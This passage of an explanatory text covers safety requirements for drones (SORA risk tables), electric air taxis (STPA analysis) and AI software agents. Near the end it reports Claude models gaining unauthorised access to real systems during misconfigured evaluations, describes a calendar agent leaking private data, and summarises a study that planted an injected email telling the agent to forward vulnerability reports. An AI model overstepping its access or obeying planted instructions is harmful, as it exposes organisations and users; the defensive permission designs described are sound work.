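| Air class | Ground class 1 or 2 | Ground class 3 | Ground class 4 | Ground class 5 | Ground class 6 | Ground class 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
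| c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

Above ground class 7, the flight belongs in the certified category.

With air class b in both places, the drone needs SAIL II over the farmland and SAIL IV over the town. In this table, the larger of the two risks alone sets the level. Lowering the ground class from 5 to 3 therefore does not lower the SAIL for an operator in air class c.

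The UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, as it stood before the October amendment, gives all uncontrolled airspace an initial class of c, even below 500 feet, because light aircraft may appear there unannounced. Unless the operator can lower that class, the farmland flight needs SAIL IV, as the town flight does.

One way to lower the air risk class is to stay within 50 feet of a power line or railway, where crewed aircraft rarely fly. The class may then drop to ARC-a, which returns the farmland flight to SAIL II. The drone could now hit the power line, but the tables don't count this hazard because JARUS leaves damage to critical infrastructure to a separate assessment.

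### Seventeen objectives, and how hard to prove them

The SAIL determines how thoroughly the operator must meet each of 17 operational safety objectives (step nine), which JARUS calls robustness. Robustness is the lower of two levels, integrity (how well a measure reduces risk) and assurance (how good the evidence is). At low assurance the operator declares that it has met the objective, at medium it supplies evidence such as test results, and at high a competent third party verifies that evidence. An excellent parachute therefore has low robustness if the operator only declares that it meets the objective.

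| Objective | Farmland (SAIL II) | Town (SAIL IV) |
|---|---|---|
| The operator is competent | Low | High |
| The manufacturer is competent | Not required | Medium |
| The design takes account of system safety and reliability | Not required | Medium |
| Essential components follow an airworthiness standard | Not required | Low |
| The radio link suits the operation | Low | Medium |
| Procedures are defined, validated and followed | Medium | High |
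| The remote crew is trained | Low | Medium |
| External services are adequate | Low | High |
| The aircraft can cope with adverse conditions | Not required | High |

The other eight objectives become stricter too. With the same aircraft, the operator has to show compliance with 11 of the 17 objectives over the farmland, all but one of them at low robustness, and with all 17 over the town, four of them at high robustness.

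In the EU, the move to the town also changes who checks the design. According to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), national authorities mostly rely on design declarations up to SAIL III. At SAIL IV, the designer needs a verification report from EASA, and at SAIL V and VI, a type certificate.

Test flights alone would hardly be enough evidence for the town. By the statistical rule used for the Bristol robot, showing a rate of one loss of control in 300 hours takes about 900 flight hours without a loss of control, which a small company can manage. Showing a rate of one in 30,000 hours takes 90,000 hours, or 31 years for a drone that flies eight hours every day. This is a good reason to ask for evidence about design, maintenance and training as well. EASA accepts an approach based on functional tests up to SAIL III but no higher.

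### Other aircraft over the same town

Now keep the town and the air class fixed and change the aircraft.

| Aircraft | Intrinsic ground class | Credit | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 g, 15 m/s | 1 | None | II |
| 0.8 m, 20 m/s | 5 | 1 for shelter | III |
| 2 m, 30 m/s | 6 | 1 for shelter | IV |
| 5 m, 40 m/s | 7 | None: it would go through a roof | VI |
| The same, with a highly robust parachute | 7 | 2 for the parachute | IV |

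A special rule puts any aircraft up to 250 g and 25 m/s in ground class 1 wherever it flies. The first aircraft qualifies, but it could carry little more than a letter. For the 5 m aircraft, whether the designer needs a type certificate depends on the parachute. The operator would have to prove to a third party that the parachute works, but that may well be cheaper than proving the whole aircraft safe.

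The relevant speed is the highest the designer allows, so an operator with a 0.8 m drone capable of 30 m/s can't qualify for the first column by promising to fly slowly. However, Unmanned Airspace's *UK CAA publishes new AMC and GM for implementing the UK SORA* reports that the 2026 revision gives credit for speed limits that software or a mechanism enforces.

Requirements change abruptly at the boundaries between population density classes. If the town grows from 4,900 to 5,100 people per km², the 2 m drone moves from SAIL IV to SAIL V and its designer needs a type certificate. Growth from 600 to 4,900 would put eight times as many people at risk but leave the drone at SAIL IV, with the same requirements.

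### Keeping the drone out of the neighbouring area

The requirements so far concern only the people under the planned route and its buffer. Step eight covers containment, the measures that stop a runaway drone from leaving that area. The operator assesses the surrounding area out to the distance the drone could fly in three minutes at full speed, with a minimum of 5 km. For the 2 m drone this distance is 5.4 km. JARUS uses the average population density in the surrounding area instead of the highest, because a runaway drone could go in any direction.

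If both routes run past a large city, so that the surrounding area averages 8,000 people per km², the town flight needs low containment and the farmland flight needs medium containment. If a festival with 100,000 visitors takes place within 1 km of the route, the farmland flight needs high containment, while the town flight still needs only low containment.

The SAIL explains this apparently backwards result. The operator over the town has already had to show that it will very rarely lose control, while the operator over the farmland has shown much less, and the city next door offsets the low risk of flying over empty fields. Considering the neighbouring ground is one of the better pieces of elicitation in SORA, since a table based only on the ground directly below would have missed the city.

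Once operators know their objectives, JARUS advises them to reconsider the flight before they assemble the evidence in the tenth step. They can change the route, the drone or the mitigations and go through the tables again, which is a quick version of York's spiral.

### What the tables assume about pilots

JARUS states that SORA applies to all levels of automation, but its definitions depend on a remote crew. A flight is "in control" when the crew can keep managing the situation without putting anyone in immediate danger. Control is lost if, among other things, the drone leaves its predefined route and the remote pilot cannot control it. Under a literal reading, a drone that loses its radio link and sensibly leaves its route to fly around a thunderstorm by itself is out of control.

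Six of the 17 objectives deal with the crew. Crew members must be trained, fit and able to coordinate. The drone must guard against their errors and allow recovery from them, and the controls must suit human users. None of the 17 titles mentions perception or decisions by software, though the requirements for avoiding other aircraft include a "decide" function. The objective on system safety could cover a faulty landing-site detector, but it is normally not required at SAIL II. JARUS does point to extra guidance for novel or complex designs at that level.

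SORA places many expectations, in van Lamsweerde's sense, on people and requires evidence that they can meet them. Uber had no such evidence for its operator in Tempe. SORA's evidence covers a pilot who flies or closely watches one aircraft, but delivery companies would like one person to supervise many. EASA has added a field to its application form for the number of drones per pilot. The UK CAA tells applicants who plan to fly several drones at once to contact it before they apply, because such flights may need policy that it has not yet released. Somebody still has to derive the requirements on an autonomous delivery drone's decisions, for example with York's combinations of fact, belief and option.

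### Looking requirements up or searching for them

A catalogue saves a lot of work. York's full HAZOP of a parcel robot had 834 lines, whereas a drone operator can find the SAIL for a flight from a few facts. Two operators with the same drone and route should get the same SAIL, and an official can check it by reading the same tables. The Bristol survey depended so much on its analysts that no outsider could have checked its list this way.

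Assessors can't use a catalogue to find a hazard that its compilers left out. JARUS describes the 17 objectives as the collected experience of many experts and a solid starting point, but warns that SORA "shall not be used as a checklist". The ground risk classes are based on only one kind of accident, in which the crew loses control and the drone hits someone.

Suppose the delivery drone hovers over a garden and lowers its parcel on a cable, and a child grabs the cable and pulls. The drone was under control until then, and the ground risk class would be the same if it had landed at a depot. An analyst using the Bristol guide words who combined "humans" with "too much interaction" might well think of the child and require the drone to release the cable above a certain load. SORA's tables don't lead an operator to this requirement, though SORA doesn't prevent the operator from adding it and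 the authority may demand it.

They can also miss conflicts between requirements because they handle ground and air separately until step seven. Below 500 feet in air class b, JARUS expects a drone to avoid other aircraft mostly by descending rapidly, which is sensible over fields but brings the drone down among roofs and people over a town.

JARUS states that SORA also does not cover collisions between two drones, dangerous cargo such as hazardous medical samples, aircraft that carry passengers, or harm to people involved in the flight, who are supposed to have consented to the risk.

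Many objectives are also not specific enough to use as requirements. One requires the radio link to suit the operation. *Who Can Safely Wait?* (2026) points out that SORA does not specify how a mobile network should divide its capacity when drones send commands, position reports and video at the same time. The paper proposes giving priority to the drone whose outdated information is becoming dangerous fastest. Another objective requires the operator to define the environmental conditions for safe flight, so the operator has to write what amounts to its own operational domain model.

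Standards bodies are filling some of these gaps, though proving that a requirement is met can still take much more work than looking it up. The British Standards Institution has published a guide because UK SORA often calls for a standard without naming one, according to Unmanned Airspace's *British Standards Institution publishes guide to UK SORA operations*. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, has written guidance for SAIL III and IV, where operators had no practical help.

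### Criticism and revision

*Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) applied an earlier edition of SORA to a drone carrying medical supplies across a city. The flight was rated SAIL V, or SAIL VI without credit for an emergency response plan, and the researchers thought that proving compliance might be prohibitively expensive. They proposed giving credit for a drone's ability to find a safe place for an emergency landing. Edition 2.5 does not list this as a mitigation, and it removed the credit for emergency response plans. However, authorities may accept further mitigations, and the UK revision of 2026 partly covers the proposal by recognising technical means of detecting people on the ground.

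*On SORA for High-Risk UAV Operations under New EU Regulations* (2023) describes the earlier ground risk classes, which depended on the drone's size, its expected kinetic energy and a type of operating scenario. Edition 2.5 replaced the scenarios with population densities, which are less vague. EASA explains that after nearly four years of use, operators and authorities had asked for fewer ambiguities and simpler procedures.

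EASA acknowledges that census maps typically show shopping, leisure and industrial areas as unpopulated, although they may be crowded at certain times. An industrial estate with 2,000 workers would therefore appear safer to fly over than the farmland in the example. Authorities can correct this by assigning these areas a high density. An operator that shows the estate is empty at night may then claim more than the usual two points of credit.

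The link between the objectives and the target is harder to check. JARUS expects its assumptions to be "both credible and conservative". The UK CAA says it is working with JARUS to supply newer accident data and validate the assumptions behind the target. Until that work is done, it treats any application that follows UK SORA as meeting the target. EASA plans to collect data on drone use and incidents, which could help to show whether operators at SAIL IV lose control as rarely as they should.

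Regulators have also relaxed some requirements. Edition 2.5 loosens the containment rules in some cases, which EASA counts as a reduced burden, but its note cites no accident data. EASA also removed JARUS's detailed cybersecurity requirements as disproportionate to the risk and instead recommends a vulnerability assessment, especially above SAIL III. A hijacked drone over a town is as dangerous as one that breaks down there, so removing these requirements leaves a gap in the European catalogue, even if JARUS's version was too burdensome.

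EASA received 855 comments when it consulted on its version. Some suggested improvements, but most commenters wanted to stay close to the JARUS text, partly so that products and services could move between countries. EASA therefore left the improvements for edition 3.0. Edition 2.0 appeared in January 2019. Edition 2.5 followed in May 2024, and the EU adopted it 16 months later.

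## Electric air taxis: requirements from the control structure

JARUS's tables for drones do not cover aircraft that carry passengers, so a company planning an electric air taxi service cannot look up its requirements there. An electric air taxi, or eVTOL (electric vertical take-off and landing), rises like a helicopter and flies on batteries. Before the first commercial flights, the UK CAA commissioned WMG, an engineering group at the University of Warwick, to study what could go wrong. The study assumes a pilot on board and no autonomous flight, but its method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), works the same way whether a person or a computer is in control.

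Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised STPA to catch accidents, including those in which nothing breaks. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines on landing. Sensors in the legs signalled the landing, but they also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded in flight, and the software shut down the engines 40 m above the surface. Such false signals were normal for these sensors, but nobody had put them in the software's requirements. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, traces the crash from a false signal to a false belief, then to a dangerous command and finally to the loss. Analysts using STPA look for such chains by starting with the loss and working backwards.

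### One command through the four steps

The Warwick study covers a flight from London Heliport to Silverstone, where the aerodrome can tell an arriving aircraft to hold (wait) outside a temporary restricted area. The worked example below applies STPA's four steps to this command. Some entries come from the study, but the figures are invented.

In the first step, analysts list losses that the people involved find unacceptable, such as a death or a destroyed aircraft. They then name the hazards, which in STPA are always states of the whole system. The two that matter here are aircraft coming too close to each other and an air taxi in flight having too little energy left to land safely. Analysts invert each hazard to get a first safety requirement, such as "An air taxi in flight shall always have enough energy to land safely". Leveson and Thomas advise against mentioning components such as the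 battery at this stage, because that would narrow the search to causes the analysts already have in mind.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what can give commands to whom, and what information comes back.

| Element | In the example |
|---|---|
| Controller | The aerodrome's traffic controller |
| Control action | "Hold outside the restricted area" |
| Controlled process | The air taxi and its pilot |
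| Feedback | Radio reports, position, remaining energy |
| Controller's beliefs | How crowded the area is; how long the air taxi can wait |

The pilot is also a controller, one level down, and commands the aircraft. An arrow in the diagram means only that a controller can send a command, and the analysts do not assume that the recipient obeys it.

The third step is to find the circumstances in which each command is dangerous. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways for this to happen.

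| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The aerodrome does not tell the air taxi to hold when the restricted area is full |
| Given | The aerodrome tells the air taxi to hold when it has no energy to spare |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The aerodrome gives the command after congestion has built up |
| Too long or too short | The aerodrome keeps the air taxi waiting after its spare energy has run out |

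The last two entries closely follow the Warwick study. Every entry must include a context, because engineers would never build in a command that was dangerous in all circumstances. The context must be the actual situation, not what the controller believes it to be. York's SACE guidance has the same rule for hazardous scenarios.

A short calculation shows how long is too long. If an air taxi arrives with energy E, needs L to land, must keep R in reserve and uses power P while it waits, it can hold for

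t = (E − L − R)/P

An air taxi with 30 kWh in its battery can circle for 6 minutes at 100 kW if it keeps 8 kWh for landing and 12 kWh in reserve. If cold weather takes away 3 kWh, it can circle for only 4.2 minutes. If the pilot has to hover at 400 kW on a warm day, it can wait for only 90 seconds. According to the CAA's *STPA-based Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations*, a helicopter can fly for three hours or more and an eVTOL for less than one. A wait that hardly matters to a helicopter pilot can therefore endanger an air taxi in the same airspace.

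In the fourth step, analysts look for loss scenarios, which explain how the danger could come about, and write requirements to prevent them.

| Where the problem lies | Scenario | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | The aerodrome does not know how much energy is left | The air taxi shall report its remaining holding time every two minutes |
| Belief | The controller thinks it can wait as long as a helicopter | The controller's screen shall show each aircraft's remaining holding time |
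| Decision rule | The controller clears aircraft in order of arrival | The controller shall first clear the aircraft that can wait least |
| Command path | The controller clears the air taxi in time, but the message arrives late | The link shall delay messages by no more than a set number of seconds |
| Controlled process | The pilot gets the message but finds the landing pad occupied | The aerodrome shall keep a pad free for every air taxi that it clears |

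Problems with feedback, beliefs and decision rules explain why a controller gives a dangerous command or fails to give a necessary one. The other two rows show how a correct command can still end badly. In the study's version of the late message, the clearance comes from NATS, the UK's air traffic control company.

The requirements still need numbers. If the latest energy report may be up to two minutes old, and the clearance takes half a minute to reach the pilot and take effect, the aerodrome must end the hold while the report still shows at least 2.5 minutes remaining.

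### From helicopters to air taxis

WMG first analysed helicopters flying to the British Grand Prix at Silverstone, because traffic that day is as dense as future air taxi traffic might be every day. In five workshops in 2023, pilots, controllers and officials helped to identify unsafe control actions. While helicopters wait to enter the restricted area, regulations rely solely on pilots looking out for each other to prevent collisions. The analysts recommended electronic devices that make aircraft visible to one another. Participants already knew about some of the dangers, but nobody had acted on them, just as Uber knew about jaywalkers but failed to act.

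The system boundary for the air taxis included the regulator, local authorities, air traffic control, the landing sites, the operator, the manufacturer, and the aircraft with its pilot. It excluded landowners, outside emergency services, and the power and data networks. The analysts treated the aircraft as a black box, assumed good visibility and a safe battery system, and left out fire. They drew five control structures, covering everything from the regulator's approvals to the landing.

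| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 317 |
| Those with high priority | 110 |
| Causes found for these 110 | 377 |
| Requirements (the CAA calls them mitigations) | 432 |
| Requirements without duplicates | 202 |
| Those with high priority | 124 |
| Those that current rules and procedures do not cover | 56 |

Of the 56 gaps, 27 also concern helicopters flying today, so the result is useful even if air taxis never become common. The study covers flying an air taxi in much less detail. More than half of the 432 requirements deal with regulatory preparation and only five with descent and landing. This is partly because the study treats the aircraft as a black box.

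### Too many requirements to read

Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues write in *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025) that STPA can produce up to a few thousand requirements for a complex system, such as helicopter operations or self-driving cars and everything around them. The air taxi study could have reached that range. The air taxi team looked for causes of only 110 unsafe control actions and got nearly four requirements from each. At the same rate, the other 207 would have added about 800 requirements. The team also used only its least detailed control structures, so more detailed ones might have added more.

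Somebody has to read each requirement, decide who is responsible for it, and find a way to test it. At 15 minutes each, just reading and assigning 3,000 requirements would take one person almost 19 weeks. Many would also need rewriting. One requirement in the study is for "robust communication protocols", which nobody can test without knowing what counts as robust. Another is to check the spam folder regularly, and an urgent requirement is easy to overlook among items like these.

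The Warwick team therefore ranked its results twice. It first ranked the unsafe control actions by the severity of the loss, the controller's position in the hierarchy, and experts' ratings of factors such as likelihood and detectability. Position matters a good deal. In the printed examples, the regulator scores 8, NATS 7 and the air taxi operator 4, which moves unsafe control actions involving paperwork up the list.

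The team then scored the requirements. The type of remedy counted for 40% of the score, with the highest marks for designs that eliminate the cause and the lowest for training and procedures. Whether existing regulations already cover the problem counted for 30%, and cost and time counted for 15% each. A simulation repeatedly varied the ratings by up to 10% and combined each requirement's average rank with how much that rank varied. Finally, the team multiplied the score by the priority of the unsafe control action.

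Two requirements in the sample that Chen and colleagues print show what this does.

| | Confirm that documents arrived | Limit delays on the link to the air taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | The regulator approves a flight too late, and nobody notices that it lacks approval | NATS clears a holding air taxi too late, when its energy is nearly gone |
| Type of remedy | Eliminates the cause | Training and procedures |
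| Covered by regulations | No | Yes |
| Severity and position | 160 | 140 |
| After experts' ratings | 148.9 | 0 |
| Final priority | Highest | Lowest |

The experts rated both remedies as cheap and quick, and the severity scores are close. The types of remedy appear to be swapped, since asking for a receipt is a procedure and a limit on delays is a property of equipment. The zero is also suspect. The printed values fit a formula that multiplies severity by one minus a hundredth of the expert score, where a low score means a critical problem, and sets negative results to zero. An expert score of 100 or more therefore gives zero regardless of severity. This happened to the late clearance, which scored 162.6, and to three others of the 15 requirements in the sample.

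The CAA had reason to give a lower rank to problems its rules already covered, because it was looking for gaps. A designer cannot use the list in the same way, because a rule against slow radio links does not make an air taxi with one any safer.

Chen and colleagues say the simulation makes the ranking objective. It can show whether small changes in the ratings would alter the order, but not whether the experts put a remedy in the right class. The limit on delays moved more than five places in the ranking between two runs, and Chen and colleagues say such cases need a closer look. They also acknowledge having tried the method only on air taxis.

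### Where the surroundings come in

STPA has no separate step for the environment or the task. Analysts describe the parts of the environment that somebody controls, such as other air traffic, as controlled processes. They record the information controllers receive about their surroundings as feedback, and how controllers interpret it as beliefs. All other conditions, such as cold weather, a queue for landing or a low battery, must go into the context of an unsafe control action. The task appears in the losses, the controllers' responsibilities, and contexts such as "during the approach".

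The wording of the context can affect a case's priority. In the CAA report, the late approval of a scheduled flight has the lowest of five priorities. When the context adds that nobody notices the missing approval, it becomes one of the 110 cases that the team analysed further.

A badly chosen boundary can hide a danger before this search begins. Suppose a power cut stops the chargers at Silverstone. Air taxis with empty batteries stay on the landing pads, and the next arrivals have to hold in the air until their own batteries run low. The power network lies outside the study's boundary, so the analysts had no controller there whose commands they could examine. They could still have listed "while the chargers have no power" as a context if somebody had thought of it.

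Some things, such as a flock of birds, do not fit well into a diagram of commands and feedback. Leveson and Thomas explain that a control structure does not usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two parts are or how fire spreads. Another example is the wind from an air taxi's rotors, which might knock over a passenger near the landing pad. The CAA report mentions this wind but leaves the procedures for later, when engineers know more about its effects.

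Leveson and Thomas also describe a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device. The device disabled any car that moved while its engine was off, as a parked car does on a ferry. The ferries could not unload until tow trucks arrived. An analyst could record this as a command given in the wrong context, but STPA has no guide word that would prompt the analyst to think of a ferry. The Bristol guide words could help analysts list what the system may encounter and then check whether each item makes any command dangerous.

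### Systems that change while they run

*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) extends STPA to systems that adjust their own controls during operation. It divides such a system into a managed part, which performs the system's task, and a managing part, which changes the managed part's settings or structure. The managing part monitors the situation, analyses it, plans a change and carries it out, using a shared store of knowledge. Each of these functions becomes a controller in the diagram, so analysts can apply the four types of unsafe control action to the change itself.

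How much they have to check depends on the kind of change. The examples here use a hypothetical air taxi whose software compensates for a failed motor.

| Type | What the managing part does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes changes that do not affect safety functions | Records motor data more often |
| I | Chooses from options that are safe in all operating conditions | Picks a tested setting for each failed motor |
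| II | Chooses from options that are safe only under certain conditions | Picks a setting that works in winds up to 10 m/s |
| III | Uses options whose safety nobody could establish in advance | Works out a new setting in flight |

For type I, analysts ask whether the software might apply a setting not on the approved list. For type II, they also ask whether its information may be out of date. If the wind has risen to 12 m/s but the software still has a reading of 8 m/s, it may choose a setting it should not use. For type III, they also ask whether the software might switch to a fail-safe setting too late or not at all.

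Diemert and Weber tried the method on published descriptions of two systems and on a simple water heater of their own.

| System | Hazards | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Wireless sensor network | 2 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
| Underwater vehicle | 3 | 45 | 60 | 50 |

In one scenario, a sensor on the underwater vehicle slows down. The software detects this, but its model of how speed affects accuracy is wrong, so it makes the vehicle go faster and the measurements become unreliable. A conventional analysis of the sensor would find the slowdown but could easily miss the software's bad response to it.

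The trials show that the extension can be used, but not that it finds more than ordinary STPA, because Diemert and Weber did not apply ordinary STPA for comparison. They wrote down only one or two scenarios for each unsafe control action because there are so many possible combinations. The whole analysis also takes place at design time, so for type III, engineers can require the software to check each new setting before using it, but they cannot inspect the settings.

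### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with fault trees, HAZOP and similar methods, STPA found all the causes that the older method found and many more, at a much lower cost. They add that in some cases the analysts did not know the system had already had an accident, and only STPA led them to its cause. Such cases are good evidence in principle, because the accident provides an answer that neither team chose. But Leveson and Thomas are STPA's main proponents, and they do not say how many comparisons there were, how the teams were chosen or how much each method found. A footnote refers readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops.

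STPA plausibly finds more because it looks for a wider range of unsafe scenarios. Slides from 2018 hosted by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, show component failures and unsafe scenarios as two overlapping circles. FMEA also examines failures that harm nobody, while fault trees and HAZOP concentrate on failures that are also unsafe. STPA adds accidents in which nothing fails, such as the Mars landing. The diagram doesn't show how often analysts find what each method looks for.

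Diemert and Weber cite several outside studies that judged STPA effective, especially for interactions between components. One study compared STPA with HAZOP, FMEA and a fourth method on automatic emergency brakes. Diemert and Weber add that researchers could also follow a system through its life and compare the hazards that occur with those the analysts predicted, though such studies are difficult to do.

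Comparing methods by their number of findings is easier but can mislead. The air taxi study would have scored 432, although 230 of those requirements were duplicates. York's comparison of its decision analysis with HAZOP was more informative because the researchers checked whether the longer analysis added any requirement for the robots. A fair trial of STPA would make the same check, with separate teams of similar experience, equal time, and a list of known accidents that neither team had seen.

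### Different analysts, and when to stop

Two teams may draw different control structures for the same system, and the rest of the analysis depends on the control structure. Diemert and Weber did not test how much the results vary, and they concede that different analysts might get widely different results. They found it helpful to build the control structure in fixed steps, but they had devised those steps themselves.

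Leveson and Thomas reply that many mistakes in the diagram do little damage. If analysts mistake a command for feedback, for example, they will not examine it in the third step, but will find the same problem when they look for missing or late feedback in the fourth. Analysts can recover from a mislabelled arrow this way, but not from a controller missing from the diagram, because it has no arrows to examine.

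They also describe the four types of unsafe control action as "provably complete". Like the Bristol team's claim, this covers only the categories and not every context in which a command might be dangerous, so analysts cannot tell from the method when they have finished. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a rough diagram and adding detail in rounds, as in York's spiral, but a team can always add another level. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, has since proposed a formal structure for loss scenarios. It should help beginners who get stuck and let reviewers find gaps, such as a failure to consider late feedback, though reviewers still have to know the system to judge whether the scenarios are good.

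The Warwick team used its ranking to decide when to stop, which conflicts with a principle of STPA. Leveson and Thomas want analysts to consider the worst case without arguing about how likely it is. The Warwick team included likelihood in its first ranking, before it had looked for causes, so it set aside 207 unsafe control actions without knowing what might cause them. An expert who has never thought of a late radio message may well rate a late clearance as unlikely. The ranking would have had a safer basis if the team had first searched quickly for one or two causes of each action.

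More requirements also mean more chances that two of them conflict, as Waymo's rules did at school buses. In *An STPA-based Formal Composition Framework for Trustworthy Autonomous Maritime Systems*, Dghaym, Hoang and colleagues combine STPA with mathematical models to find such conflicts. They apply the method to a seabed survey by uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft that cannot avoid collisions by themselves. The mission software therefore has to give each vehicle a safe plan before it starts and change the plan when an obstacle appears. If a vehicle loses contact for a set time, it follows a plan agreed in advance. The researchers write the requirements in a formal language and use software to help prove that they are consistent, repeating this whenever STPA yields new requirements. Requirements can be proved consistent even if they overlook a hazard, such as a fishing boat.

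Language models might suggest contexts such as the fishing boat. Chen and colleagues cite a case study of STPA with ChatGPT by Qi, Zhao, Khastgir and Huang (2025). A model can fill in the four types of unsafe control action for hundreds of commands in minutes, but the Warwick team already had more requirements than it could use. Suggestions of contexts, such as a power cut at the chargers or a car on a ferry, would be more useful. To test this, researchers could give one group of analysts a model and another the Bristol guide words, then count the dangerous contexts from real accident reports that each group finds and the hours it spends discarding useless suggestions.

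## AI software agents: tasks set after the design is finished

The designers of a software agent often don't know what users will ask it to do, whereas the designers of an air taxi know that it will carry passengers between landing sites. A software agent is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, connected to tools that let it read files, send email or run code. The model reads a user's request, chooses a tool, reads the result and chooses again, until it treats the job as done.

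| Part | For a software agent | Example: a company's email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The model, its instructions, tools and permissions | May read shared folders and send email |
| Environment | The files, services and people it can reach | Customer files, colleagues, anybody with an email address |
| Task | Whatever a user types | "Send Northfield the latest quote" |

Permissions are part of the agent because they limit what it can do, as brakes and motors do for a car. They also determine the size of its environment: permission to send email outside the company adds everyone with an email address to it.

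### Why lists of scenarios fall short

York's team could list twelve things that might happen while a parcel robot follows its path, because they knew in advance that it would follow one. A software agent gets its task after the design is finished. With three tools, it can make 729 different sequences of six calls, and with 30 tools it can make 729 million. Analysts also can't dismiss a sequence based on its tools alone, because opening a file and then sending an email may be what the user wanted or may leak information.

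Users also ask for things nobody planned for. *Robust, Observable, and Evolvable Agentic Systems Engineering* (2025), a proposal for moving requirements work to run time, gives the example of a meal-ordering system that fails when a customer asks for a gift card. A conventional program returns an error, but an agent with a payment tool might look for another way to buy the card, and no one has analysed that behaviour.

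Even an expected request such as "Prepare for a business trip" leaves out the budget and whether the agent may pay for anything. Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, keeps Jackson's relation between assumptions, specification and requirement, but lets the specification change over time. Just before acting, the agent fills the gaps in the request from company policies and records. After acting, it checks the result in the world, for instance by looking for a booking confirmation instead of relying on the booking system's "success" reply. Park offers two cases worked through on paper as a conceptual proof, so the approach still needs trials. It also depends on current policies and records, since an outdated travel policy would give the agent a wrong specification.

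### A calendar agent with one job

One way around the problem is to narrow the agent's task. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, argue that precise safety requirements are hard to write for a general-purpose agent, and analyse one that only resolves calendar conflicts. In their example, a user books a sensitive medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues, even though every tool works and nobody attacks the system.

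They adapt STPA by asking who is affected, what each person values and how the agent could violate it. The user values privacy and the other attendees value prompt notice, which leads to two requirements:

- Notification emails contain only essential details of the event, and no private information unless the user authorises it.
- When the agent changes an event, it promptly notifies every other attendee.

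A language model may misread either sentence, so Doshi and colleagues turn both into rules that a separate program can check before each tool call. One rule is that data private from a recipient must not flow into an email to that person, and the other is that one email to each attendee must directly follow every change. Other rules let the agent take safe actions without asking the user, or make it ask.

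The team then modelled the agent in Alloy, a formal language whose analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. The analyser quickly found a leak without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still move a meeting and tell the participants. The proof covers a model of the agent and assumes that the data is labelled correctly. If the calendar marks the appointment as public, the agent can obey every rule and still reveal it.

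The rules can also conflict, as Waymo's did at school buses. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious option of forbidding the agent to send emails once it has listed the user's events. If the agent has to list events to find a clash, it could then never send the notifications that the other rule requires.

### Worked example: the latest quote

Suppose a company lets an agent handle its sales email, and an employee types "Send Northfield the latest quote". Northfield is a customer with a folder on the company's server. York's form for hazardous scenarios works here too.

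| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Hazardous scenario | The agent is answering a customer; the customer's folder contains an internal cost calculation; the agent attaches it |
| Environment assumption | Every file in a customer's folder may go to that customer |
| Requirement on behaviour | When the agent sends a message outside the company, the message shall contain only information that its recipients may see |
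| Requirement on permissions | While the agent works for a customer, it shall be able to send only to that customer's registered addresses, and the mail server shall hold any attachment not marked "cleared" until an employee approves it |

The assumption is false if a colleague saves the cost calculation in the wrong folder. The requirement on behaviour still describes what the company wants, but no program can fully check it, because that would take information about what every recipient is allowed to see. The mail server can enforce the requirement on permissions even when the model misinterprets the request.

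Even with that protection, the agent could open the cost calculation and mention the profit margin in its message without attaching the file. The engineers could prevent this by also denying the agent access to uncleared files while it writes to customers. The design would then rely on employees clearing files correctly, which is easier to audit than the contents of every folder.

Approval also takes time. If the agent sends 300 messages a day and an employee needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking them all takes two and a half hours. If the employee checks only messages with uncleared attachments, and these are one in 20, the work takes seven and a half minutes. Doshi and colleagues warn that people who get too many confirmation requests become used to them. An employee who no longer checks carefully fails to meet what van Lamsweerde calls an expectation, and the design relies on it.

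Assumptions about the limits of an agent's environment can be false too. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. As Tarre reports in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026), the models' instructions described a simulated environment with no internet access, but the test environments were misconfigured.

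Engineers can test such a limit directly on the email agent. Before each release, they try to send a message from its account to an unregistered address and confirm that the mail server blocks it.

### Permissions written for each task

If the employee instead types "Send the auditors everything we have on Northfield", the agent has to include the cost calculation that it had to withhold before, so permissions that suit one request are wrong for the other. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) makes the same point about access rules in general, and classes sending an email as safe only under certain conditions.

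In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) have a language model write new permissions for each request. The model sees the request and information the developers trust, such as the list of email addresses, but not incoming messages, which an attacker could have written. For "respond to any urgent work emails", the model might let the agent send mail only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbid it to delete anything. An ordinary program then enforces these permissions.

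The two Google researchers tried this on 20 invented office tasks and averaged the results over five trials. They also planted an email with instructions for the reader to forward messages about security vulnerabilities.

| Permissions | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding? |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes of any kind | 0 | Yes |
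| Written for each task | 12.0 | Yes |

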